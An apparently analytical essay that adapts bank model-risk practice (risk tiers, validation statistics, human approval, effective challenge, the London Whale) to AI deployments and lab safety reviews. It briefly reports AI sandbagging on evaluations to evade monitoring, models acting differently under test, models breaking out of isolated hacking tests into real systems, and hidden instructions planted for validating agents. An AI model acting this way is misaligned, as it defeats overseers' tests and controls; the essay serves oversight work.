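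These objections are right about misuse by outsiders, so materiality tiers cannot replace capability thresholds. The objections are weaker for accidents and sabotage by the model, because an agent needs access to damage a training run or drain an account, and that access depends on the deployment. Google's reviewers may consider how large and how public a deployment is, so the number of users counts as exposure even for misuse. The size of the loan portfolio, however, does not carry over from banking to AI as a measure of exposure.

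### Making capability a minimum

A lab can keep both rankings by letting the model's capability class set a minimum tier, which the use can raise but never lower. The rule is

$$T = \min(T_{\text{capability}},\ T_{\text{use}})$$

because the smaller number is the higher tier. OpenAI already applies something like this to its research. It requires its strictest security for any work involving Astra, whatever the work is for, and also for all other cyber-related work, even with a weaker model. Either the model or the use can put a task in the strictest group, and neither can take it out.

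Suppose a model below every threshold sets no minimum tier for its deployment. A model above any threshold would set a minimum of Tier 2 if the lab's safeguards are on and have passed their tests, and Tier 1 if the deployment runs without some of them. Of the four deployments, only the research agent runs without some of the public filters.

| Deployment | Tier from use | Model below every threshold | Model above a threshold |
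|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Customer-service chatbot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Payments agent (pilot) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lab's research agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the drafting assistant changes tier, but that could be expensive. If the bank with 720 lightly checked entries ran them all on such a model, and Tier 2 review took two extra person-weeks per entry, it would need about 31 more people. Most of them would be investigating the same abilities in the same model. The minimum should therefore consist mainly of safeguards that the lab tests once and the deployer confirms are switched on. Reviewers can then divide their time according to how each entry uses the model.

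The research agent's permission to change training code puts it in Tier 1, whatever the model's capability rating. This tier from use matters most while the model is below every capability threshold. Google deems such a model acceptable for further development and deployment, so capability alone would give the agent no special attention. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, even a High rating in self-improvement calls for protection against theft but no extra check on the code the model writes. OpenAI has since added an alignment test that Astra had to pass before internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

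The capability minimum matters when the agent's owner wants a lower tier. The owner might point out that a person approves every change, and reviewers might rescore the use to Tier 2 after testing that control. The agent still stays in Tier 1 if its model is above a capability threshold and runs without its usual filters. Someone other than the owner assesses the model's capabilities, though the owner can dispute the agent's purpose.

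Once the agent is in Tier 1, giving it a more dangerous model cannot raise its tier any further. The lab therefore has to keep its capability policy in force alongside the tiers, including any extra security or pauses that policy requires. A lab that tried to merge the two into a single ranking would probably lose the stricter requirements.

The tests used to assign a capability class can also be wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. A model that did this on its own could be placed in too low a class, which would also make the minimum too low. The research agent would still be in Tier 1, because the lab can read its permissions from the systems it connects to, and failing a test doesn't change them.

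## What each tier requires before and during use

A tier has no effect until a company attaches duties to it, so ranking the payments agent and the drafting assistant differently changes nothing if both get the same tests and approver. Supervisors name the duties that should grow with a model's rank but let each bank decide by how much. OSFI, for example, gives no review interval for any rating.

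### Turning rank into duties

The table below gives one possible set of duties for a company with three tiers. The last column names the supervisors that link each duty to a model's rank or to the consequences of its failure. The entries in the three tier columns, including the intervals, are illustrative.

| Duty | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Supervisors that link it to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
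| Depth of testing | Full validation on real past cases, deliberate attacks, and a test of every limit | A sample of real cases and known kinds of failure | A short standard checklist | OSFI, Prudential Regulation Authority, OCC |
| Approver | A committee of senior executives | The head of the owner's department and the head of validation | The owner's manager | OSFI |
| Permissions | Only those in the inventory entry, with limits the system cannot change | Named data, and actions that staff can reverse | No actions outside the tool itself | OSFI, OCC |
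| Human control | Approval before any irreversible action, until tests justify approving only exceptions | Monitoring with the power to stop the system | The user reads the output before using it | OCC |
| Monitoring | Automatic alerts and a daily sample | A weekly sample | Usage figures every quarter | OSFI, Prudential Regulation Authority |
| Full review | Every year, and every three months during a pilot | Every two years | Every three years | OSFI, Prudential Regulation Authority |

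According to the payments agent's inventory entry, a person reviews only mismatched invoices and the first payment after a supplier changes its bank details. Under this table, the bank would need test results before letting the other payments through without approval.

OSFI does not expect the risk that remains after controls to drive how an institution governs a model, though owners may ask for lighter duties because their controls have reduced the risk. It wants the institution to consider reviewers' findings, along with the rating, when setting limits on use and deciding how intensively to monitor. After a bad test result, the institution could therefore cut the payments agent's limit from $500 to $100 without changing its tier.

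### Validating a model that nobody can fully explain

The April guidance from the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies divides validation into three parts. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, including its assumptions and choice of data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected as products, customers or markets change. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) describes the same three parts for predictive models and argues that the principles also apply to generative AI, although the detailed tests will differ.

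Conceptual soundness is the hardest part of validation to carry over to frontier models. The developer of a credit score can explain to a validator why missed payments carry so much weight. Nobody can explain a frontier model's choice of words in the same way, and a deployer usually knows little about how the lab trained it. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) lists vendors' limited disclosure as a problem for this part of validation. In its approach, reviewers examine the model specification, including the instructions and settings.

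The Federal Reserve accepts that a review of theory may be impractical for some models, and suggests measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models instead. A deployer can also test the system one component at a time. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) recommends running controlled variants of the model, instructions, search and tools to find which component caused a failure. For example, if a bank's chatbot quotes last year's overdraft fee but answers correctly when a tester gives it the current price list, the fault is probably in the document search.

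Swapping components gives a validator weaker evidence than an explanation would, because the results cover only the cases tried. A validator who understands a formula can work out what it will do with a new applicant.

Outcomes analysis is harder for a chatbot than for a credit model, because a lender eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted, while a customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice. Somebody has to grade the answers, and human graders are slow, so companies increasingly use another AI model as the judge. Payzun and colleagues at Prometeia, which has validated generative AI for financial institutions, list nineteen pitfalls of using AI judges. Judges may give higher scores to longer answers or to answers from models in their own family, and several judges may make the same mistake because they share the same weaknesses. They recommend using different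 kinds of judge and checking the judges' grades against those of human experts.

Checking whether the payments agent paid the right amount is easier, but a correct payment can hide a dangerous method. For example, the agent may have copied the supplier's bank details from an email instead of the bank's own database, and the email happened to be genuine. A validator would catch this only by reading the trace, the record of the agent's steps and its calls to other software. Payzun and colleagues want validators to check traces for the choice of tool, the values the agent passed to it, and its permissions.

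Ongoing monitoring matters more when the other two parts are weak. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) argues that nobody can validate a language model exhaustively, because people can express the same task in many ways. It recommends continuous validation and controls that operate while the system runs. It also treats a material change in the distribution of a model's responses as a possible warning. If a chatbot used to pass 8% of its conversations to staff and now passes 3%, it may have improved, or it may have stopped recognising questions it cannot answer.

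### How many clean tests are enough

A validator who runs 100 tests and sees no failures has learned something, but less than the result suggests. If a system fails on each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, this chance must be no more than 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

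The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000.

If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the claimed rate, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The company should decide in advance how many trials it will run, because a team that restarts the test after every failure will eventually get a clean run by luck.

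*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models for tool hallucinations, in which a model makes up part of a call to other software. Each model faced 60 probes through an interface that enforced a fixed format for calls and 60 through one that did not. Claude Opus 4.8 had no hallucinations with the enforced format, but a test this small shows only that the rate is below about 5%.

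Even that is too generous, because the model made no call at all in 70% of those probes. It didn't fail in any of the 18 calls it did make, but so few calls are consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%. Without the enforced format, it hallucinated in 13% of its probes, so testing the model through one interface would have badly misled a deployer that connected it through the other.

Banks seem to publish few results from their own tests of generative AI. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) describes a pilot in which innovation staff at an unnamed global bank used it to assess financial controls, draft parts of credit memos, and rewrite internal procedures. The rewriting drew on 30,000 existing procedures with 40,000 users. People had graded the credit-memo drafts, but grading of the control assessments was still in progress, and the results for the procedures relied on an estimated baseline.

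The paper acknowledges that the pilot did not record sample sizes, confidence intervals or agreement. Without the sample size, a reader cannot turn a score into an upper limit on the failure rate. No failures in 20 memos is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%, while no failures in 2,000 memos is consistent with a rate of only up to 0.15%. A validator could not approve a Tier 1 use based on the pilot's scores, although they may help the bank choose between two models.

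### When clean tests mislead

The $3/p$ rule gives the failure rate for cases like those in the test. If real use includes other kinds of case, the overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of real cases of kind $k$ and $p_k$ is the failure rate for that kind. Imagine that 1% of a chatbot's customers write while a fraudster is pressing them to move money, and that the chatbot gives a fifth of them harmful advice. Its failure rate is then at least 1 in 500. A test set of 3,000 ordinary questions about fees and opening hours could easily contain no such customers and produce no failures.

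Similar cases also count for less than their number suggests. A bank might replay 300,000 old invoices through its payments agent without moving any money. If they came from 40 suppliers, each supplier contributed 7,500 invoices, probably with much the same layout. A rough correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of independent trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

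Here $m$ is the number of invoices per supplier and $\rho$ measures how strongly results for the same supplier are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Even if $\rho$ is only 0.01, the 300,000 invoices provide less information than 4,000 independent ones. They could support a claim of about 1 in 1,300, which is much weaker than 1 in 100,000.

An agent's failure rate on fraud is not fixed, because an attacker who finds one invoice that fools the agent will send it again. An agent that handled 300,000 honest invoices correctly might accept that fraudulent one every time. Validators therefore need people to attack the system deliberately, and should report those results separately from the tests on ordinary cases.

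A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on tests. A model that was careful only during tests would worry a validator more, because it could pass any number of them, and running more of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

The best partial remedy is to make the test as close to real work as possible. For several weeks, the bank could run the agent on live invoices while staff continued to make the payments, then compare the agent's proposed payments with theirs. The agent would have few clues that it was being tested. It might still detect that its payments never appeared in the accounts, so the bank should keep checking its behaviour after giving it authority to make payments.

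### Testing the chatbot and the payments agent

A chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 1,000 gives ten customers a day a bad answer. That may be tolerable if the answers are about opening hours. To show that the failure rate is below this level, the deployer needs 3,000 test conversations with no failures. Grading them at five minutes each would take one person 250 hours, or about six working weeks.

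For advice that could cost a customer their savings, the deployer might want a rate below 1 in 100,000. Grading 300,000 conversations by hand would take one person more than 13 years. An AI judge makes this feasible, but the deployer has to allow for its mistakes. If the judge catches 80% of bad answers, the number of conversations rises to

$$\frac{3}{0.8 \times 0.00001} = 375{,}000$$

If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of good answers, people have to spend about eight working weeks checking roughly 3,750 of them. To estimate the 80%, the deployer has to give the judge a large set of bad answers that people have already identified. The deployer also needs 375,000 realistic conversations, and if another AI model writes them, they may be as repetitive as the invoices.

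The payments agent is harder to test by counting. At 30 payments a day, the pilot would produce about 1,800 between 2 November and its review on 29 January. If none were wrong, the bank could say that the failure rate was below 1 in 600, which might satisfy its accountants while the limit is $500. But if the bank then expanded the agent to 1,000 payments a day, a failure rate just below 1 in 600 could still mean more than one wrong payment every day. Reaching 300,000 payments at the pilot's pace would take 40 years.

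The bank can learn much more by testing the limits. A tester can try to make the agent pay $501, exceed $10,000 in a day or pay a supplier who is not on the approved list. If ordinary code in the payment system blocks these payments, a few attempts and a review of the code are better evidence than thousands of clean invoices, because the code treats every payment over $500 the same way. The claim that the agent "almost never" makes a large mistake then matters less, because the payment system would stop one.

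Testers still have to think of the right limits to test. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that analysts generally cannot list an agent's dangerous scenarios in advance. It points to reverse stress testing, in which analysts start with a disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. The bank's reviewers might assume that the agent has lost $1 million and ask how. Under a limit of $10,000 a day, the loss would take 100 days, so either nobody reconciled the accounts for months or somebody raised the limit. Both possibilities suggest controls that a test of the agent's accuracy would not cover.

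### Human approval and the power to stop

The OCC framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. In Morrison Foerster's summary, a human "in the loop" reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice between them may depend on the possible consequences of the system's actions, how autonomous and reversible those actions are, and how many there are.

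Approval suits payments because a wrong payment may be impossible to recover, but the value of approval depends on how often the approver notices an error. If the agent gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and the approver catches 90% of the errors, 1 payment in 10,000 still goes out wrong. At 30 payments a day, though, the approver would see a mistake only about once every seven weeks, and most people would start clicking "approve" without much thought.

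The bank can measure the approver's catch rate by adding 50 false invoices to the queue, with payment blocked. If the approver catches 45, the 90% is a fair estimate. If the approver catches 20, the form should not record human approval as a strong control.

Monitoring should be judged mainly by whether a person can act before the harm is done. An agent that makes one $500 payment a second would reach its $10,000 daily cap in 20 seconds. The duty manager, who can cancel its access within five minutes, could prevent the next day's losses but not that day's. The cap protects the bank much better than the manager does. If the bank removed it and raised the limit to $50,000 a payment, the agent could send out $15 million in those five minutes.

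The chatbot would be useless if a person had to approve every answer, so it makes more sense to monitor a sample. If reviewers read 100 random conversations a day and the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, they should find a bad answer about once every ten days. If the rate rises to 1 in 100, they should find about one a day and would probably notice the change within a week. They would almost certainly miss a fault that affected only five customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The deployer needs to search separately for the rare events, for example by sending a reviewer every conversation that mentions moving savings.

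A deployer can also require approval for just a few kinds of answer. The chatbot might explain the refund policy by itself but need staff approval before promising a refund. This keeps the approver's queue short, and the approver can understand the consequence of each decision.

### Staff, costs and backlogs

There seem to be few public figures on what validation costs banks, how many validators they employ or how long models wait for validation. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority suggests making a senior manager responsible for sufficient resourcing, and Canada's OSFI wants institutions to be able to show that they have the structure and resources to support sound governance. Neither supervisor gives a staffing ratio.

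The duty table allows a rough estimate for the bank with 800 entries. Assume 80 are in Tier 1, 240 in Tier 2 and 480 in Tier 3, and that a review takes twelve, three and one person-weeks respectively. With the intervals in the table, the yearly work is

$$\frac{80 \times 12}{1} + \frac{240 \times 3}{2} + \frac{480 \times 1}{3} = 1{,}480 \text{ person-weeks}$$

or about 32 people. The Tier 1 reviews account for almost two-thirds of it. If the bank reviewed Tier 1 every two years, it would need about 22 people. The true figures might be lower, since the Prudential Regulation Authority notes that periodic revalidation is typically less detailed than the first validation.

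In October 2025 the OCC confirmed that US community banks do not have to validate their models annually (*OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*). Its examiners will not criticise a bank solely for how often it validates its models, provided the frequency suits the bank's risks. The OCC said it was correcting misinterpretations of earlier guidance, which suggests that some banks or examiners had treated annual validation as compulsory.

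This is sensible for a small bank with a few stable regressions, because repeating the same tests every year on an unchanged formula is unlikely to find much. It is a poor precedent for a frontier model, which the lab may replace several times a year. An AI deployment therefore needs reviews after changes as well as on fixed dates.

A validation backlog can grow quickly even when the team is only slightly too small. If ten new Tier 1 deployments arrive each month and the validators can finish eight, 24 will be waiting after a year, and a new arrival will wait three months for its review to start. After three years the wait will be nine months, and the lab may have withdrawn the model by then.

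AI may help validators work faster, but by how much is uncertain. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) notes that one earlier project compared its AI modelling team with entries in data-science competitions, but did not compare its AI validation team with ordinary automation. A bank that replaced manual work with agents might therefore credit the agents with savings that a simple script could have produced. The paper's approach keeps an automated workflow without a language model running as a comparison and a fallback, then authorises agents for individual tasks. The paper also warns that documents from a model's developer could contain hidden instructions to the validating agent. A developer who wanted a favourable report would have a motive to add them.

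### Use before validation is finished

A long validation queue encourages owners to ask to use models before they are validated. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies allow this in urgent cases, with warnings and extra controls, but set no time limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority is stricter, at least for material models. It treats use of an unvalidated model as an exception, which should be temporary and have senior management's support.

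OSFI lets institutions give a new model a provisional rating and confirm it during review or approval. Institutions can also approve a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for those weaknesses, or if the "model stakeholder group" justifies its use. OSFI's definition of a stakeholder includes the model's owner and users, so the people who want the model may be the ones who justify it.

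There seem to be no public figures on how often temporary approvals become permanent, but it is easy to see how it could happen. When the payments pilot begins, staff can still enter every payment by hand. Six months later, two of them have moved to other jobs and suppliers are used to faster payment. Stopping the agent would cause immediate trouble, while another extension would take one email. The extension seems safe because nobody has seen a wrong payment, but a few thousand payments without a known error are weak evidence that a rare, expensive failure won't happen.

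This gets worse as the agent's use expands. The bank approved early use for an agent with a $500 limit and 40 suppliers, but the owner may ask for a higher limit before the validators have finished reviewing the agent at the original one. The approver may treat each increase as a small change to an agent already in use.

The bank can reverse the default by putting an expiry date on the permission itself. If the payment system cancels the agent's access on 29 January unless somebody renews it, doing nothing stops the agent instead of extending its use. Each renewal could require a more senior approver, and the limits could stay fixed until validation ends. Staff should also keep entering some payments by hand, because a manager who has no other way to pay suppliers will almost certainly renew.

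## Independent challenge in banks and at AI labs

An expiry date on the payments agent's access is of little use if the person who decides on renewal always approves it. Banks rely on effective challenge so that approval is sometimes refused. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies want effective challenge at every stage, from a model's development to its monitoring. The challengers need expertise, independence and standing, and a serious lack of any one removes most of the benefit of the other two.

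Suppose a review team notices a serious flaw 90% of the time, reports it frankly in 90% of those cases, and gets it fixed in 20% of the cases it reports. The chance that the flaw gets fixed is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \approx 0.16$$

Hiring people who notice every flaw would raise this only to 0.18. If managers instead acted on 40% of the reports, it would double to 0.32. A company that wants better challenge may therefore gain more by changing who can stop a launch than by hiring reviewers who notice more flaws.

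### Expertise, independence and standing

Reviewers need expertise that matches the deployment. A reviewer of the payments agent should know how criminals forge invoices and how a language model can follow text in an invoice as if it were an instruction. Few people know both, so a bank may have to pair an accountant with an engineer.

A reviewer's independence depends on what they stand to lose by objecting. A validator whose bonus comes from the accounts-payable department will find it harder to fail that department's agent. The agencies warn about conflicting incentives between reporting lines, for example between groups that develop models and groups that validate them.

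A reviewer's standing is easiest to see after a disagreement with the owner. If the owner wants to start on Monday and the reviewer wants another month of tests, one of them has to give way. A reviewer who can only write a memo has less standing than one who must sign off before the payment system grants access.

Banks usually divide this work among three "lines of defence". The first is the people who build and use the model. They test it and own its risks. The second is a separate risk function, which normally includes the validators. The third is internal audit, which judges whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. The agencies say internal audit would generally not repeat the validation. For the payments agent, accounts payable would test the invoice matching, a validator would try to make the agent pay $501, and an auditor would later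 check what happened to the validator's findings.

SR 26-2 doesn't require this arrangement. It makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The consultancy KPMG reads this as a move away from rigid organisational design. The change is smaller than it sounds, since the 2011 guidance already treated independence as a way to get the incentives right, not as an end in itself.

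The change helps a small deployer, which can ask an engineer from another team to review its chatbot without creating a department. But it also makes reviews harder to check, because an expert needs days to assess "rigour", whereas an outsider can check a reporting line in a minute. A bank that has cut its validation team will be tempted to claim that the remaining reviews are more rigorous.

### The London Whale

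JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss is a good test of whether structure is enough, because the bank had all three lines of defense. Its management task force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a report in early 2013 on what happened inside the bank.

The bank's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion, mostly deposits that the bank had not lent out. Some of its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that people in the market called him the London Whale.

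The bank limited such risks with value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a short period. At JPMorgan this meant one day and 95% confidence, so losses should exceed the figure on about one trading day in twenty. In the simplest version, with daily returns that follow a bell curve,

$$\text{VaR} = 1.645 \times \sigma \times V$$

where $V$ is the portfolio's value and $\sigma$ is the volatility, the typical size of a day's percentage change. A $1 billion portfolio with a volatility of 1% has a VaR of about $16 million. Halving the estimate of $\sigma$ halves the VaR, though the portfolio is exactly as dangerous as before.

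In January 2012 the investment office's positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and other senior executives approved a temporary limit of $140 million. They expected the bank to be back under its original limit soon, because the office was about to get a new VaR model that would produce a lower number.

The people whose risk that model measured pushed for it. According to the task force, the trader who told the modeller to build it was the modeller's boss at the time. The trader, the modeller and the office's own market-risk staff all believed the old model was too conservative. The modeller had never built a VaR model, and the office gave him little support.

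He submitted it in late November 2011 to the Model Review Group, which sat outside the investment office. The reviewers noticed that staff produced the VaR figure by copying and pasting data between Excel spreadsheets, and wrote an action plan to automate the process. But they required only limited back-testing (checking a model's past estimates against what then happened) because the office lacked the older data for a longer test. They also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate.

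The investment office pressed the reviewers to hurry. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The reviewers approved the model at the end of January, before anyone had automated the spreadsheets.

One spreadsheet contained an error in a formula for the change in a rate. The modeller had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the two calculations are

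$$\frac{110-100}{(110+100)/2} \approx 9.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{110-100}{110+100} \approx 4.8\%$$

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every change came out at half its proper size. The task force thought the error had probably halved the measured volatility where it occurred and so lowered the VaR, but could not tell by how much. In the spring, the reviewers also discovered that one step of the calculation used a pricing program that the modeller had written himself and they had never approved. They had thought the office was using a vendor's software.

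When the office adopted the new model, its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and gave the traders room to take more risk. The derivatives portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. On 10 April it lost about $400 million. Three days later, the bank reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the whole investment office, about a sixth of the 10 April loss.

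On 10 May JPMorgan announced that it had gone back to the old model. The restated average was $129 million, more than the original limit for the entire bank. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In January 2013 the OCC ordered improvements, including to the bank's model risk management. That September the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority imposed penalties totalling about $920 million, and the CFTC added $100 million in October. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012.

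The losses came from the trades rather than the model, and traders hid some of the losses by recording their positions at favourable prices. The old model might not have stopped the trades. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly responded by raising or ignoring the limits.

### Which condition failed

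The Model Review Group was formally independent. Its members did not work for the traders or share in the portfolio's profits. The reporting structure needed no correction, but the investment office still put pressure on the reviewers, which made them less independent than they looked.

The reviewers knew enough to find the most important practical weakness, the manual spreadsheets. But they made a serious mistake by accepting that a sophisticated model needed no comparison with its predecessor. A comparison would have shown that the new model cut the VaR by about half, and somebody would have had to explain why.

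The clearest failure was in the reviewers' standing. They had at least formal authority to refuse the model, but they identified a flaw, asked for a repair and let the model into use without it. The investment office then had no reason to spend money on automation, because it already had the lower number it wanted. A condition on an approval has force only if the approval lapses when the model's owner misses the deadline.

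The case supports the agencies' view that a separate department doesn't guarantee a rigorous review. But it is a poor argument for dropping the department, because the people closer to the traders were even less inclined to object.

When a new measurement gives a lower risk figure for an AI deployment, the reviewer can ask who benefits. Suppose a chatbot is about to lose its approval, and that week its owner replaces the AI judge that grades its answers and the reported failure rate halves. The reviewer should run the old and new judges on the same conversations before accepting the improvement.

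### Reviewers inside the labs

AI labs have many internal critics. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of harmful unauthorised actions by Anthropic's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Publishing the internal review was unusually open, since banks seldom publish their validators' reviews.

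Internal reviewers at a lab probably have the best expertise available. They can run unreleased models, read the training code and ask the people who wrote it. But they are less independent, because they work beside the developers, and a successful release benefits their employer and often raises the value of their own shares. Bank validators have a milder form of the same conflict.

A critic's standing within the organization is harder to judge from outside. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, executives make the final decision, so a critic has to persuade people who are also responsible for the company's growth. In a bank, the head of model validation normally reports through the risk function to a chief risk officer with access to the board, which gives a persistent validator another way to press an objection.

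OpenAI's decision in September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that internal test results can stop a release. The public doesn't know whether the people responsible for the product resisted or had already decided that the model was not worth releasing. If they agreed with the decision, it did little to test whether challengers have enough standing to prevail over objections.

Boards can supply some of the standing that internal safety researchers lack. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee on safety and security the power to delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, though it had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But these bodies get most of their information from management and staff. JPMorgan's board had the same difficulty with a VaR figure that was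 half what it should have been.

Labs publish much less about anything like a third line. An internal auditor at a lab would ask whether the tests took place before the release, who saw the results, and which of the reviewers' requests are still open. The auditor would not repeat the tests, such as a biology test.

### What outsiders have seen

Government institutes and private evaluators depend less on the lab for their pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its hacking tests. The institute's staff are public servants with technical expertise, but a test report doesn't by itself delay a launch.

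METR has had the most access inside the companies. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger from AI agents that labs use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

An outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer has read anything, because staff may find them while gathering the material. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity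 incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic's staff, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, because they had to prepare a complete file for someone else. The episode resembles JPMorgan's trade surveillance, where the firm checked its data but assumed one source needed no checking.

### METR's October review

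One section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assessed the risk that the company's models would act against its intentions in high-stakes settings, and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing. During Anthropic's review of the text, METR made small changes in response to comments but changed none of its conclusions.

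Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly for a different reason, which was that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

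A bank validator would recognise this as agreeing with a model's output while criticising the model. If the low risk depends on the AI models' limited ability, the conclusion no longer holds as they improve, so the next report cannot simply repeat the argument.

### METR's November assessment

The work METR published on 5 November went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. That is about 27 person-weeks, more than twice the earlier staffing estimate for a Tier 1 validation.

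They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They didn't try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received that access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access it gave still exceeded METR's expectations.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but this was very uncertain. Most of the team agreed on the estimate, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The part based on benchmarks uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9,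 and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A person can finish ten experiments in the time one used to take without learning anything that improves the next model.

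Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when a redaction mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports METR's comment that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

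On the same day, METR published a second review, on the August report's section about automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research.

Comparing two versions of the August report gives the best example of what access can do. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed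 readers better than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure with methods whose estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. But the threshold was 2, so the wording determined whether the company appeared to be above or below it. Anyone reporting a borderline VaR or a materiality average of 3.4 faces the same temptation.

### METR as a challenger

The reviews differ enough to judge them separately. The ratings below are rough.

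| Reviewer | Expertise | Independence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal reviewers | Strong, with access to the models | Limited, because they review colleagues' work | Depends on the executives who decide |
| METR, October review | Strong, but it saw only the company's own report | Fair, though Anthropic could veto publication | Weak |
| METR, November assessment | Strong, with extensive data but no trial of unreleased models | Fair to good, since METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Weak, though publication carried some influence |

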